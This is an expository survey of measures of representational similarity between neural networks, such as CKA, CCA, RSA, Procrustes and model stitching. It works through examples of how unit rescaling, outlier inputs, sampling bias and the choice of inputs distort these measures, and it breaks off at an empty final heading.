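Take four inputs and two units. Unit A has activations (1, 1, 0, 0), and unit B has (1, 0, 1, 0). After centring, the two columns are orthogonal and both have length 1, so XᵀX is the identity matrix. Now scale unit A by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. For the new representation Y, the diagonal of YᵀX is (10, 1) and that of YᵀY is (100, 1), with zeros elsewhere, so

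CKA = (10² + 1²) / (√2 × √(100² + 1²)) = 101/141.4 = 0.71.

CCA remains at 1. In the new representation, unit A accounts for 99.01% of the variance, so SVCCA with the usual 99% cut-off would discard unit B.

In a layer of p uncorrelated units with equal variance, scaling one unit by α gives

CKA = (α² + p − 1) / √(p(α⁴ + p − 1)),

which approaches 1/√p as α grows. With 512 units the limit is 0.04, a score that normally suggests two unrelated networks, even though these two give the same output for every input. Duplicating units has a similar effect. *Contravariance Theory* lists it among the changes irrelevant to a task that nevertheless affect RSA and CKA.

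If we instead rotate the original activations by 45 degrees, CKA stays at 1. But the rotation sends the third input's activations from (0, 1) to (−0.71, 0.71), and no ReLU unit can output −0.71.

Making CKA invariant to the scale of single units as well would not fix this. Every invertible matrix is a rotation, followed by a rescaling of each axis, followed by another rotation (counting reflections as rotations). As Kornblith and colleagues point out, a measure invariant to both rotation and the rescaling of single units must therefore be invariant to every invertible linear map, as CCA is. So a measure for ReLU layers has to be sensitive to rotation.

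Godfrey and colleagues built two measures of this kind. The first divides each unit's activations by their length, then reorders the units to bring the two representations as close together as possible. If δ is the remaining distance between two layers of d units, the score is 1 − δ/(2√d). The second modifies CKA by replacing the dot product with the largest product between matching coordinates, which most rotations change but reordering doesn't. The table applies the first measure and the standard ones to the two-unit example, with Procrustes expressed as a cosine after the best rotation.

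| Measure | Unit A scaled by 10 | Both units rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA, PWCCA and linear regression | 1 | 1 |
| RSA with Euclidean distances | 0.87 | 1 |
| Procrustes cosine | 0.77 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.71 | 1 |
| ReLU-matched Procrustes | 1 | 0.62 |

Only the last measure gives the maximum score to the change that a ReLU network can compensate for and a lower score to the one it can't. The difference matters for interpretability. Godfrey and colleagues counted how many units of a ResNet-50 matched a human concept, and the number fell as they rotated the activations away from the original axes. The number didn't fall in a version of the network without the ReLU at that point.

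Armenta tested three large trained image classifiers by rescaling each unit by a random factor between 0 and 2 and compensating downstream. The average CKA between the original and rescaled activations, over 50 rescalings per network and with 25,000 images, was 0.91 for ResNet-152, 0.90 for DenseNet-121 and 0.94 for GoogLeNet. The expected score would be about 0.75 if all the units were uncorrelated and had equal variance. The measured scores are higher, probably because units in trained networks are correlated, so each strong direction spreads over many units and the random factors partly average out.

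In the same study, pairs of different architectures had CKA scores between 0.36 and 0.54. Moderate rescaling therefore lowered CKA less than a change of architecture did, but it could easily obscure a difference between scores of, say, 0.93 and 0.97. The scores after rescaling also depend on the range of factors Armenta chose, and a wider range would lower them.

### Which measure fits which part of a network

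Zhao and colleagues conclude from the work of Godfrey and colleagues that two representations should count as equivalent if they differ only by a symmetry of the layer's activation function. By this standard, the right measure depends on the layer. Queries, keys and values in an attention head without rotary encoding allow any invertible map, so CCA suits them. ReLU hidden units need a measure that ignores only reordering and positive rescaling.

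CKA suits the residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm and merged gains, which allows only rotation and uniform scaling. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) examines a standard procedure that is sensitive to rotation. The procedure decides how many principal components to keep by comparing the variances of the real components with those obtained after shuffling each coordinate separately. Rotating the stream leaves the real variances unchanged but alters the shuffled ones. In a controlled comparison, the number of components changed for 1,141 of 1,200 texts, while rotation-invariant scores stayed the same up to rounding error.

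A measure matched exactly to the symmetries isn't necessarily the best one for comparing separately trained networks, which may differ by much more than a symmetry. Godfrey and colleagues tested this by stitching, in which the early layers of one network feed the later layers of another through a small trainable connection. A connection that could apply any linear map and shift to the channels almost restored the original accuracy. One that could only reorder and rescale channels did clearly worse, though it lost less than ten percentage points at all but one layer. Their ReLU-matched Procrustes score was also lower than the rotation-invariant one, at 0.62 against 0.77 for the third layer. Symmetries explain a large part of the difference between these networks. The rest may be a real difference in how they represent images, or another kind of equivalence that nobody has described.

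### The scales that training produces

Defenders of CKA reply that trained networks aren't arbitrary points on their orbits. The worked example scales one unit by 10, and normal training may never produce such a network. If every network trained with a given recipe has similar scales, as Pal and Rai's retrained classifiers did, differences in scale have little effect on CKA comparisons between them.

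There is good reason to expect this when training includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights. Suppose a ReLU unit's incoming weights have length a and its outgoing weights have length b. Rescaling keeps the product ab fixed, and a² + b² is smallest when a = b. Weight decay therefore pulls a unit with lengths 1 and 2 towards √2 each, where any further rescaling would increase the penalty. Godfrey and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of the symmetries doesn't account for this.

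Small remaining differences in scale lower CKA only slightly. *POUR* (2025) proves that if every unit's scale changes by at most a small fraction ε, CKA with the original falls by no more than a constant times ε. In the two-unit example, scaling unit A by 1.1 lowers CKA to 0.996, and scaling it by 2 lowers CKA to 0.86.

This reply works for networks trained with the same procedure, but the CKA score then depends on what that procedure tends to produce, including how it scales units, as well as on what the network computes. When two networks are trained differently, for example one with weight decay and one without, a low score may reflect only a difference in scaling. Researchers can check this for ReLU layers by rescaling each unit so that its incoming and outgoing weight vectors have equal length before computing CKA, and seeing whether the score changes.

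### Identifiability and the final layer

The argument for ignoring all linear maps is strongest at the output. Identifiability research studies how much a model's behaviour determines about its interior. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) consider models that assign probabilities to labels (or next tokens) by applying softmax to the dot products f(x) · g(y). Here f(x) is the final representation of the input x, with m coordinates, and g(y) is the unembedding vector of label y.

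Suppose two such models, with functions f, g and f′, g′, give identical probabilities for every input. The logarithm of the ratio between two labels' probabilities is then the same in both, so for any label y and a fixed reference label y₀,

f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x) · (g′(y) − g′(y₀)).

For m chosen labels, let L be the matrix whose columns are these unembedding differences in the first model, and let L′ be the corresponding matrix for the second. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). If L is invertible, f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀf′(x), so the same linear map takes f′(x) to f(x) for every x. The result requires the representations and the unembedding differences to each span all m dimensions. This diversity condition also makes the map invertible.

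This holds even if the two models have completely different architectures up to that point, provided that m is the same. Their behaviour determines the final representation up to an invertible linear map, and CCA ignores such maps. So mean CCA between the two final representations is 1, while CKA may be much lower even though the models behave identically.

Real models are never exactly equal, so Nielsen and colleagues also prove an approximate version. Mean CCA must be close to 1 if the average squared difference between the models' logits is small compared with the variance of the logits along the weakest of their m main directions. But two models can be arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which standard training in effect minimizes, and still have a low mean CCA, because large differences in the logits of very improbable labels hardly affect the divergence.

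The theorem covers only the last representation before the softmax, so it gives no reason to prefer CCA in earlier layers. Even at the output, the architecture can limit which linear maps are possible. In a transformer with RMSNorm and merged gains, every final vector has the same length after normalization. A linear map between two such models must preserve that length for every input, and if the inputs produce enough different directions, only a rotation can do so. CKA therefore also gives these models a score of 1 whenever their output probabilities agree exactly.

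## How similarity scores go wrong in practice

Two networks that compute the same function can have a low CKA score because of rescaling. Researchers have also found several problems with similarity scores that occur without rescaling.

### What one distant input does to CKA

Linear CKA compares dot products, which grow with the size of the activations, so a few inputs with very large activations can outweigh all the others. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how strong this effect can be. They start from a centred representation X and make a copy in which one group of inputs, S, stays in place while all the others move a distance c in the same direction. As c grows, the CKA between X and the copy approaches

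ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/E‖x‖² × √D.

Here ρ is the fraction of inputs in S, m is their average activation vector, and E‖x‖² is the average squared length of the activation vectors in X. D is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal directions of X. It estimates the representation's effective number of dimensions. D is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction, and p if the variance is split equally among p directions. The direction of the move doesn't appear in the formula.

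When c is large, almost all the variance in the copy comes from the gap between the two groups. CKA then reflects only how much of X's structure follows the same split, which is usually very little if one group is small.

In the previous section's example with four inputs and two units, moving one input away from the other three gives ρ = 1/4. Moving the other three instead gives the same result, because centring removes the average. All four activation vectors have the same length after centring and D is 2, so the limit is 1/3 × 1 × √2 = 0.47. With 10,000 inputs divided equally among the same four positions, moving a single input lowers the limit to 0.00014. But the input has to move a long way, since CKA is still about 0.99 when it has moved ten times its original distance from the centre, and about 0.45 at a hundred times.

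Davari and colleagues saw the same effect in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Moving the representation of one of 10,000 images far enough lowered CKA drastically, and a much shorter move was enough when they moved a whole class. They moved the class in a direction that did not cross any boundary of a linear classifier, so the same classifier could label both the original and the moved representations with over 90% accuracy, even though CKA between them fell to almost zero.

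The network's output can also stay the same. If the next layer's weights are orthogonal to the direction of the move, that layer's weighted sums don't change. Positive rescaling can have nearly the same effect. Suppose a ReLU unit is active only for images of frogs. Multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 1,000 moves the activations for frog images far from all the others, and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 keeps the output the same.

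### Networks trained to produce a chosen CKA map

Researchers often summarize a network by its CKA map, a grid of the CKA between every pair of layers. Davari and colleagues tested how freely they could choose this map. They took a trained CIFAR-10 network with a test accuracy of 85.9% and trained it further to match a target map while keeping its original outputs. The procedure put less weight on matching the target map whenever accuracy on held-out images dropped too far.

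The network reached 85.5% accuracy with a target in which all layers were alike, and 85.4% with one in which all layers were as different as possible. The team also used drawings as targets, including a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot. The resulting maps closely resembled the drawings, and accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 85.7%.

Equal accuracy shows that the CKA map does little to constrain a network's performance. It doesn't prove that the networks compute the same function, since two networks can make the same number of mistakes on different images. In the network whose layers all became alike, part of one class had moved far from the other images in the last hidden layer. This shift wasn't built into the training goal, and it is the kind that the theorem describes.

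Davari and colleagues caution that many applications may never encounter such shifts, and say they don't mean to cast doubt on CKA in general. They are most concerned about cases where the researcher doesn't know or control how a model was trained, as with models downloaded from the internet. But there is evidence that the problem can arise naturally. Thao Nguyen and colleagues found that very wide or deep networks contain a large block of layers with high CKA to one another, and later traced the block to a few dominant images. Davari and colleagues made the block disappear from wide networks with little change in accuracy. In a network five times the normal width, for example, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 93.2%.

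### Deleting information without lowering CKA

CKA can also be too high. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on correct labels with one that had memorized random labels and one that had never been trained. The early layers of all three had fairly high CKA with one another, although their filters looked completely different and were not equally useful for classification. This is probably because even untrained early layers preserve much of the similarity between the raw images.

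Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured how much useful information a representation can lose before a similarity measure detects the loss. They deleted principal components from BERT's last layer one at a time, starting with the weakest, and at each stage trained a linear probe to tell positive sentences from negative ones. The probe's accuracy was initially 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. Their baseline was the distance between two BERT models trained from different random seeds.

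| Measure | Components deleted before the distance exceeds that between seeds | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA responds so late because it depends on squared variances. If we delete some components, the CKA between the original and what remains is the square root of the kept components' share of Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance of component i. Suppose one component has variance 100 and 99 others have variance 1 each. Deleting all 99 removes almost half of the total variance, but CKA is still 0.995.

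PWCCA did better on this test but failed another. The PWCCA distance from layer 7 of one BERT model to layer 7 of another with a different seed was greater than the distance to any other layer in the first model, so changing the seed affected PWCCA more than changing the layer did.

To compare the measures more systematically, Ding and colleagues collected sets of representations that differ in known ways. In each set, they computed the distance from the representation with the best accuracy on some task to every other representation, and checked whether larger distances went with larger differences in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations for language models.

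| What varies | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and seed | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Deleted components and seed | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentences that defeat a common shortcut | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

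No measure did best in every test. Procrustes distance had the highest average, and Ding and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for better measures. All three measures nearly failed the tests in the last two rows.

The third row also casts some doubt on using the distance between two seeds as the yardstick in the deletion test. The 100 models in that row differed only in their fine-tuning seed and did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the difficult sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three measures partly tracked these differences in accuracy, even though Ding and colleagues computed them only from ordinary sentences. The distance between two seeds may therefore reflect real differences in behaviour as well as noise.

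### Too few inputs and too many units

If two representations consist of independent random numbers, their CKA should be 0. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, give the value that the usual formula returns instead. For n inputs and layers of p₁ and p₂ units, when all three numbers are large, it is

1/√((1 + n/p₁)(1 + n/p₂)).

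With 50,000 inputs and 512 units per layer, this is 0.01, which is small enough to ignore. With only 1,000 inputs, it is 0.5 for layers of 1,000 units and 0.91 for layers of 10,000 units.

CKA can give unrelated networks a high similarity score because of the diagonals of the two tables it compares. A diagonal entry is an input's dot product with itself, which is about p for p random units. An off-diagonal entry is a sum of p products with random signs, so its typical size is only √p. As p grows, both tables become a large constant diagonal surrounded by relatively small noise, so they are nearly the same whatever the networks compute.

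The standard correction, debiased CKA, leaves out the diagonal and adjusts the centring to match. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) showed in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* how much this matters for brain data, where each additional input requires expensive scanner time. They compared two image classifiers with fMRI scans of three people who had looked at the same 720 images. As a control, they shuffled the scans so that each was paired with the wrong image.

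Ordinary CKA was only slightly lower for the shuffled scans than for the real ones. Debiased CKA was about zero for the shuffled scans and slightly positive for the real ones. Only the debiased version reproduced the known pattern in which early visual areas of the brain resemble early layers of a classifier. With magnetic recordings (MEG) instead of fMRI, ordinary CKA again indicated some similarity, but the score was the same for real and shuffled data. Debiased CKA showed no similarity.

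Murphy and colleagues took this to mean that debiased CKA no longer depends on the number of units. Chun and colleagues show that this is true only if the real similarity is zero. A brain recording captures a small sample of the neurons in a region, which adds noise to every dot product. In the numerator of CKA, the noise from two separate samples averages out. In the denominator, each table is multiplied by itself, and squared noise doesn't average out. Debiased CKA is therefore too low, by a factor of about

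1/√((1 + (D₁ − 1)/p₁)(1 + (D₂ − 1)/p₂)),

where D₁ and D₂ are the participation ratios of the full populations. For two samples of 200 neurons from one population with 300 equally strong dimensions, the factor is 0.40, although the true CKA is 1.

Chun and colleagues' estimator also leaves out products that use the same neuron twice. They tested it on recordings from about 1,000 electrodes in each of two monkeys. Two separate sets of electrodes in the same brain area of the same monkey should have a similarity score of 1. The older estimators gave much lower values, while the new one came close to 1 even with few electrodes.

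This changed one conclusion about brains and networks. Image classifiers matched V1, an early visual area, and IT, a late one, about equally well relative to how well the two monkeys matched each other. The classifiers' own scores were lower in IT than in V1, but so were the monkeys' scores with each other (about 0.3 compared with about 0.6), so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that classifiers are poor models of late vision. People who study artificial networks can usually record every unit, so this second bias affects them mainly if they use only some of the units.

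### Do large models converge?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as neural networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network was trained on images and another on text. One piece of evidence was that more capable language models had higher similarity scores with vision models. But larger models also tend to have wider layers, and width alone raises CKA when there are few inputs.

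Gröger and colleagues identify a second way that model size inflates the scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report only the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 scores, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304. The highest of 2,304 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 144.

Their correction works for any similarity measure:

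1. Compute the score s as usual, including the search for the best pair of layers.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, in the same way for all its layers, and repeat the whole computation. Do this many times, for example 200.
3. Find the threshold τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

A raw score of 0.7 becomes 0.25 if τ is 0.6, but 0.67 if τ is 0.1.

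Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with matching text, following Huh and colleagues' procedure. For each measure, they computed how strongly its scores correlated with the language model's ability. Mutual nearest neighbours, in the last row, is the average fraction of an input's ten nearest neighbours that two models share. By chance it would be about 10/1,023, or 0.01, however wide the layers are.

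| Measure | Correlation with ability, raw scores | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

More capable models agree more on which inputs are close to which. They don't seem to agree on how close, because a version of CKA limited to short distances showed no similarity after calibration. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. They found the same pattern between language models and video models.

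They describe their result as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, not a refutation. If two models agreed on all distances, they would also agree on neighbours, so evidence for shared neighbours is compatible with both hypotheses. The calibrated correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 are much weaker than the raw ones but not zero. Some layers had eight times as many units as there were inputs, which makes chance-level CKA very high and leaves little room for a higher score. A study with many more inputs than units would better test whether global convergence exists.

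### The choice of inputs

Similarity scores depend on the kind of inputs as well as their number. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, computed CKA for all pairs of 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. They checked whether the pairs that were most similar on one dataset were also the most similar on another. This was usually true for self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, but held less consistently for models trained to classify images or to match them with text. Pairs with middling similarity varied the most. Models found to converge on one dataset therefore may not converge on another.

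Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, argue that the choice of inputs matters more than the choice of measure. To show that a choice makes a result wrong and not just different, they needed a case with a known right answer. They used vowels because the distances between them can be calculated from two resonant frequencies of the vocal tract. A representation scores high if its distances between vowels match these acoustic distances. The study covers 27 representations, from pretrained speech models to simple measurements of the sound spectrum, and 15 languages.

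The pretrained models had an advantage of 0.0545 over the spectral measurements, but if two analysts each pick five English vowel categories at random, their estimates of this advantage differ by 0.146 on average. Increasing the number of categories from 5 to 28 barely changed the estimate, by 0.005. The advantage was similar in size with RSA, CKA and Procrustes, at between 6.7% and 9.4% of the gap between an untrained network's score and a perfect score.

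Seemingly routine data-cleaning choices also changed the scores. In Polish, discarding short vowels cut the spectral measurements' lead from 0.047 to 0.002. Merging the 28 English categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 and those of the six strongest by only 0.03, so coarse categories made weak representations look better.

The paper's title is broader than its results. Five categories give only ten distances to compare, so large differences between random draws are not surprising. With 14 categories, two random draws ranked the 27 representations in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.93, higher than the 0.87 between the rankings from RSA and Procrustes. Khaous and Wisniewski say that the choice of categories changes the ranking more than the choice of measure does only when there are few categories. Their results on which categories to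 compare come only from English. Still, the results give a good reason to report exactly which inputs were compared.

### The ReSi benchmark

In 2025, Klabunde and colleagues published ReSi, a benchmark that extends the approach of Ding and colleagues to 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Each architecture has ten copies trained from different seeds, which makes 45 pairs. Two of the tests check whether pairs with less similar representations differ more in accuracy or outputs.

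*From Layers to Networks* (Khandaita and Gerken, 2026) reports results for 24 existing measures and several new ones. One of the new measures, AD-CKA, combines several layers before comparing networks. It turns each layer's similarities into a matrix of probabilities for a random walk between inputs, then multiplies these matrices. Two inputs then count as close only if a chain of steps through the layers connects them. The table shows rank correlations for some of the measures, and a good measure should have a high positive correlation.

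| Measure | BERT, accuracy | SmolLM2, accuracy | SmolLM2, outputs | ResNet-18, accuracy | VGG-19, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | −0.33 | – | – | −0.02 | 0.11 |
| Procrustes | −0.14 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Linear CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.36 | −0.20 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.24 | −0.11 | 0.07 |
| AD-CKA | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

No measure does well in every case. CKA is among the better measures for SmolLM2, a small language model, but is useless for BERT on the same task. For the image classifiers, most of the correlations could be noise. Even 45 independent pairs of networks would often give correlations of up to 0.3 by chance, and these pairs aren't independent, because each network appears in nine of them.

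AD-CKA also did better than the older measures on Ding and colleagues' hardest tests, with correlations of 0.41 for antonyms and 0.20 for numbers. This suggests that some information about behaviour is spread over several layers. But layers from the whole network worked best for predicting accuracy, while the deepest layers worked best for predicting outputs. So someone using the measure on new networks would have to choose the layers without knowing which choice will work.

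### Model stitching

Some researchers test whether one network can use another's representation, rather than comparing the geometry of the two. In this method, called stitching and used by Godfrey and colleagues, they connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and train only the connection, which is usually a linear map plus a constant. If the combined network performs almost as well as the network that supplied the later layers did on its own, the two representations count as similar.

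Stitching avoids many symmetry artifacts because the connection between the networks can learn to undo any reordering, rescaling or rotation of the units. However, stitching can make networks look similar when they rely on completely different information. Smith and colleagues reported this in 2025, and *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) reproduced it in a simple experiment.

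In one experiment, researchers trained one network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and another on copies with an added pixel whose colour indicated the class. The second network learned to rely on the pixel and did little better than guessing on ordinary images. But when the researchers stitched its early layers to the later layers of the ordinary network and tested the combination on images with the pixel, the combination agreed closely with the ordinary network. The two networks identified the class from different features, one from the pixel and the other from the object's shape, but both represented the class, so the connection only had to translate one representation of it into the other.

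The connection can also learn a shortcut itself. Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched together two networks trained on images without such pixels, then trained the connection on images that contained them. The combined network used the pixels to some extent, although neither original network had learned to.

They propose a stricter test, which they call invariance-aware stitching:

1. For each training image, start from random noise and adjust it until the front network represents it almost exactly as it represents the image.
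2. Train the connection on these artificial inputs, using the end network's own response to each of them as the target.
3. Measure agreement with the end network on ordinary test images.

If the front network uses only the pixel, an artificial input for "cat" must have the right pixel but doesn't have to look like a cat. The end network won't respond to it as a cat, so the connection can't learn the translation that made ordinary stitching succeed. In the experiment, agreement between the pixel network and the ordinary one fell to chance in the deeper layers, while two networks that differed only in their random seed remained more similar.

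The stricter test also changed an earlier conclusion about networks trained to resist adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes). In 2023, Balogh and Jelasity had found that these networks were similar to ordinary ones when compared by stitching. Under the stricter test, the resistant networks were more similar to one another than to ordinary networks, and more similar than ordinary networks were to one another.

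If the researchers train the connection to predict the correct label instead of the end network's response, the artificial inputs make little difference and the old problem returns. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has an independent standard for how similar two networks are, so they had to judge the method by whether its results seemed sensible. They tested it only on image classifiers.

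### Which failures come from symmetry and which from statistics

More data would remove the statistical failures. As the number of inputs grows, chance-level CKA approaches zero, so wide layers and searches over many pairs of layers no longer inflate the scores. Recording more neurons removes the underestimate that Chun and colleagues found. If collecting more data is impossible, shuffled controls and corrected estimators partly correct for these errors.

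These corrections don't address symmetry. In the previous section, making one of two units ten times larger lowered CKA to 0.71, and the score would still be 0.71 with a million copies of each input. The unit that responds only to frogs is an extreme case of the same problem. Rescaling can also change which inputs are nearest neighbours, so a similarity that remains after calibration may still depend on the arbitrary scale of the units.

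Several of these failures come from neither symmetries nor a shortage of data. CKA gives more weight to high-variance components, so it stays high when weak components are deleted. Deleting them isn't a symmetry, since it removes information that later layers might use. The choice of vowels or image datasets determines which part of a representation is compared. Ordinary stitching can undo the standard symmetries and has thousands of training images, but it can't distinguish a network that recognizes cats from one that recognizes a coloured pixel, because it tests only whether the class is available to later layers.

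## How far a network's function fixes its internal geometry

Scaling up one unit of a ReLU layer can lower CKA without changing the network's function. That example applied one kind of symmetry to one unit, so it doesn't show how much combining all the symmetries could change a layer's representational geometry. This question has an exact answer for the simplest networks.

### Two linear layers

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies networks with two linear layers, f(x) = W₂W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the network still has a hidden representation, W₁x. Linearity also makes it possible to write down every pair of matrices that minimizes the error on a given training set.

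Suppose the network has to return two numbers unchanged. W₁ and W₂ can both be the identity matrix, or W₁ can add the second number to the first and W₂ can subtract it again.

| | Identity matrices | Add, then subtract |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden activations for the input (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Hidden activations for the input (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Cosine similarity of the two | 0 | 0.71 |
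| Sum of all squared weights | 4 | 6 |

Both networks compute the same function, but two inputs that are unrelated in the first are fairly similar in the second. Conversely, keeping W₁ and replacing W₂ with a different matrix changes the function but not the representation.

Larger networks have more of this freedom, because the hidden layer can carry information that the task doesn't need, as long as W₂ cancels it. In a task that links items to their places in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues found an optimal solution whose hidden activations form the shape of an elephant. They also moved networks at random among equivalent solutions and used linear regression to predict one network's activations from another's. How well this worked depended mainly on which kinds of solution they compared, and much less on whether the two networks computed the same function.

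### Noise in the weights

Many trained networks have a geometry that reflects their task, so something must favour those solutions. Braun and colleagues considered three possible causes. Good performance on new data can't be a cause in these networks, because test error depends only on the product W₂W₁. Neither can robustness to noisy inputs, because input noise also passes through that product.

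Noise in the weights has a different effect. Suppose random errors N₁ and N₂, with independent entries of variance σ², disturb W₁ and W₂. The output then changes by W₂N₁x + N₂W₁x + N₂N₁x. For a network with k outputs, the average squared size of this change is

σ²(‖W₂‖²‖x‖² + k‖W₁x‖²),

plus a term that is the same for every solution of a given width. Large outgoing weights amplify the errors in W₁, and large activations amplify the errors in W₂. Averaged over the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the expression is 4σ² for the first network in the table and 6σ² for the second. No solution with two hidden units does better than 4σ², and only those in which W₁ is a rotation or reflection reach it. In all of them the two inputs have a dot product of 0, so robustness to weight noise leaves a single geometry.

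Braun and colleagues prove the general version. The solutions most robust to weight noise minimize the sum of squared activations and squared outgoing weights, and they all have the same similarity matrix, which contains the dot product of the hidden activations for every pair of inputs. Minimizing the sum of all squared weights also leaves just one similarity matrix. The two matrices usually differ, but they are the same if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

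ReLU networks behave similarly. Braun and colleagues trained one with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits, then changed its weights until the activations for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants. The network still predicted the same class for every training image, which is a weaker condition than preserving its function. Other weight changes preserved the function exactly but produced a similarity matrix that no longer reflected the digit classes. Noise in the weights harmed the altered networks more than the original one.

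### Adding, duplicating and scaling features

Theiss and colleagues give a fuller account for nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. They call a unit's activations over a chosen set of inputs a feature, and they count networks of different widths as members of the same orbit if they compute the same function through known symmetries. Every symmetry in their catalogue changes the hidden layer through three operations or their reverses:

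- Scaling multiplies a feature by a nonzero number, and the outgoing weights compensate.
- Duplication replaces a unit with several copies that share its outgoing weight. A unit with outgoing weight 6 can become three copies with outgoing weight 2 each.
- Addition inserts new units that have no effect on the output, either because their outgoing weights are zero or because their contributions cancel.

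Some symmetries that look different reduce to these operations. For example, because ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), a unit that computes ReLU(−z) can replace one that computes ReLU(z) if other units supply the missing z. The new unit is active exactly where the original was inactive. This swap removes one feature and adds another.

The effect on the geometry is easy to calculate because every dot product between two inputs is a sum over units. If vⱼ is the feature of unit j, written as a column with one entry per input, the similarity matrix is K = Σⱼ vⱼvⱼᵀ. Theiss and colleagues split this sum into two parts:

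K = Σᵢ γᵢfᵢfᵢᵀ + Σₖ γₖuₖuₖᵀ.

The function requires the features fᵢ in the essential part but not the features uₖ in the auxiliary part. The weights γ are positive, and rescaling the units can give them any positive values.

Bends in the function determine which features are essential. A ReLU unit bends the output along its boundary, the set of inputs for which its weighted input plus bias is zero. The strength of the bend is the length of the unit's incoming weight vector (including the bias) multiplied by its outgoing weights. Let β be the total of these products over all units with the same boundary. Unlike the γ's, β is an invariant. If β is zero, the bends cancel and the units are auxiliary. Otherwise, the function bends at that boundary, and every network in the orbit must have at least one unit with it.

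In their ICML abstract, Theiss and colleagues call the auxiliary part "symmetry-induced noise". It is noise only in that it carries no information about the function, but the auxiliary features can be highly structured, as a small example shows.

### Six solutions to XOR

In the XOR task, a network receives two numbers that are each 1 or −1 and must give a positive output if their signs differ and a negative one if they match. Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 ReLU networks with two hidden units on these four inputs, starting from different random weights, and 296 of them reached almost zero loss. After correction for unit order and scale, the 296 networks fell into six groups of 25 to 88. In three groups the hidden units depend only on the difference between the two inputs, and in the other three only on their sum.

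Let d = (x₂ − x₁)/√2 and s = (x₁ + x₂)/√2. One solution of the first kind computes 2 ReLU(d) − ReLU(d + √2) + 1/√2, and one of the second kind computes ReLU(s + √2) − 2 ReLU(s) − 1/√2.

| Input | Activations, difference network | Activations, sum network | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | (0, 1.41) | (0, 0) | −0.71 |
| (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1.41, 0) | 0.71 |
| (−1, 1) | (1.41, 2.83) | (1.41, 0) | 0.71 |
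| (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (2.83, 1.41) | −0.71 |

The two networks' outputs agree on all four inputs but not elsewhere. At (0, 0), for example, the difference network gives −0.71 and the sum network gives 0.71, so they compute different functions. Their geometries also differ, with a correlation of −0.03 between their dot products over the six pairs of inputs.

If we add the sum network's first unit, ReLU(s + √2), to the difference network with an outgoing weight of zero, the difference network's output stays the same for every input, however large the new unit's incoming weights are.

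| Network | Correlation with the sum network | Correlation with the original difference network |
|---|---|---|
| Original difference network | −0.03 | 1 |
| With the extra unit | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| With the extra unit, incoming weights and bias tripled | 0.99 | 0.08 |

The last network computes exactly the same function as the first, but their geometries are almost uncorrelated. The last network's geometry is nearly identical to the sum network's, even though the sum network computes a different function. A neuroscientist who used this kind of correlation, a standard form of RSA, would conclude that the last network solves the task the way the sum network does.

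Auxiliary units with no outgoing weight are easy to spot, but others can have large outgoing weights that cancel, which makes them harder to recognize.

### One function, almost any geometry

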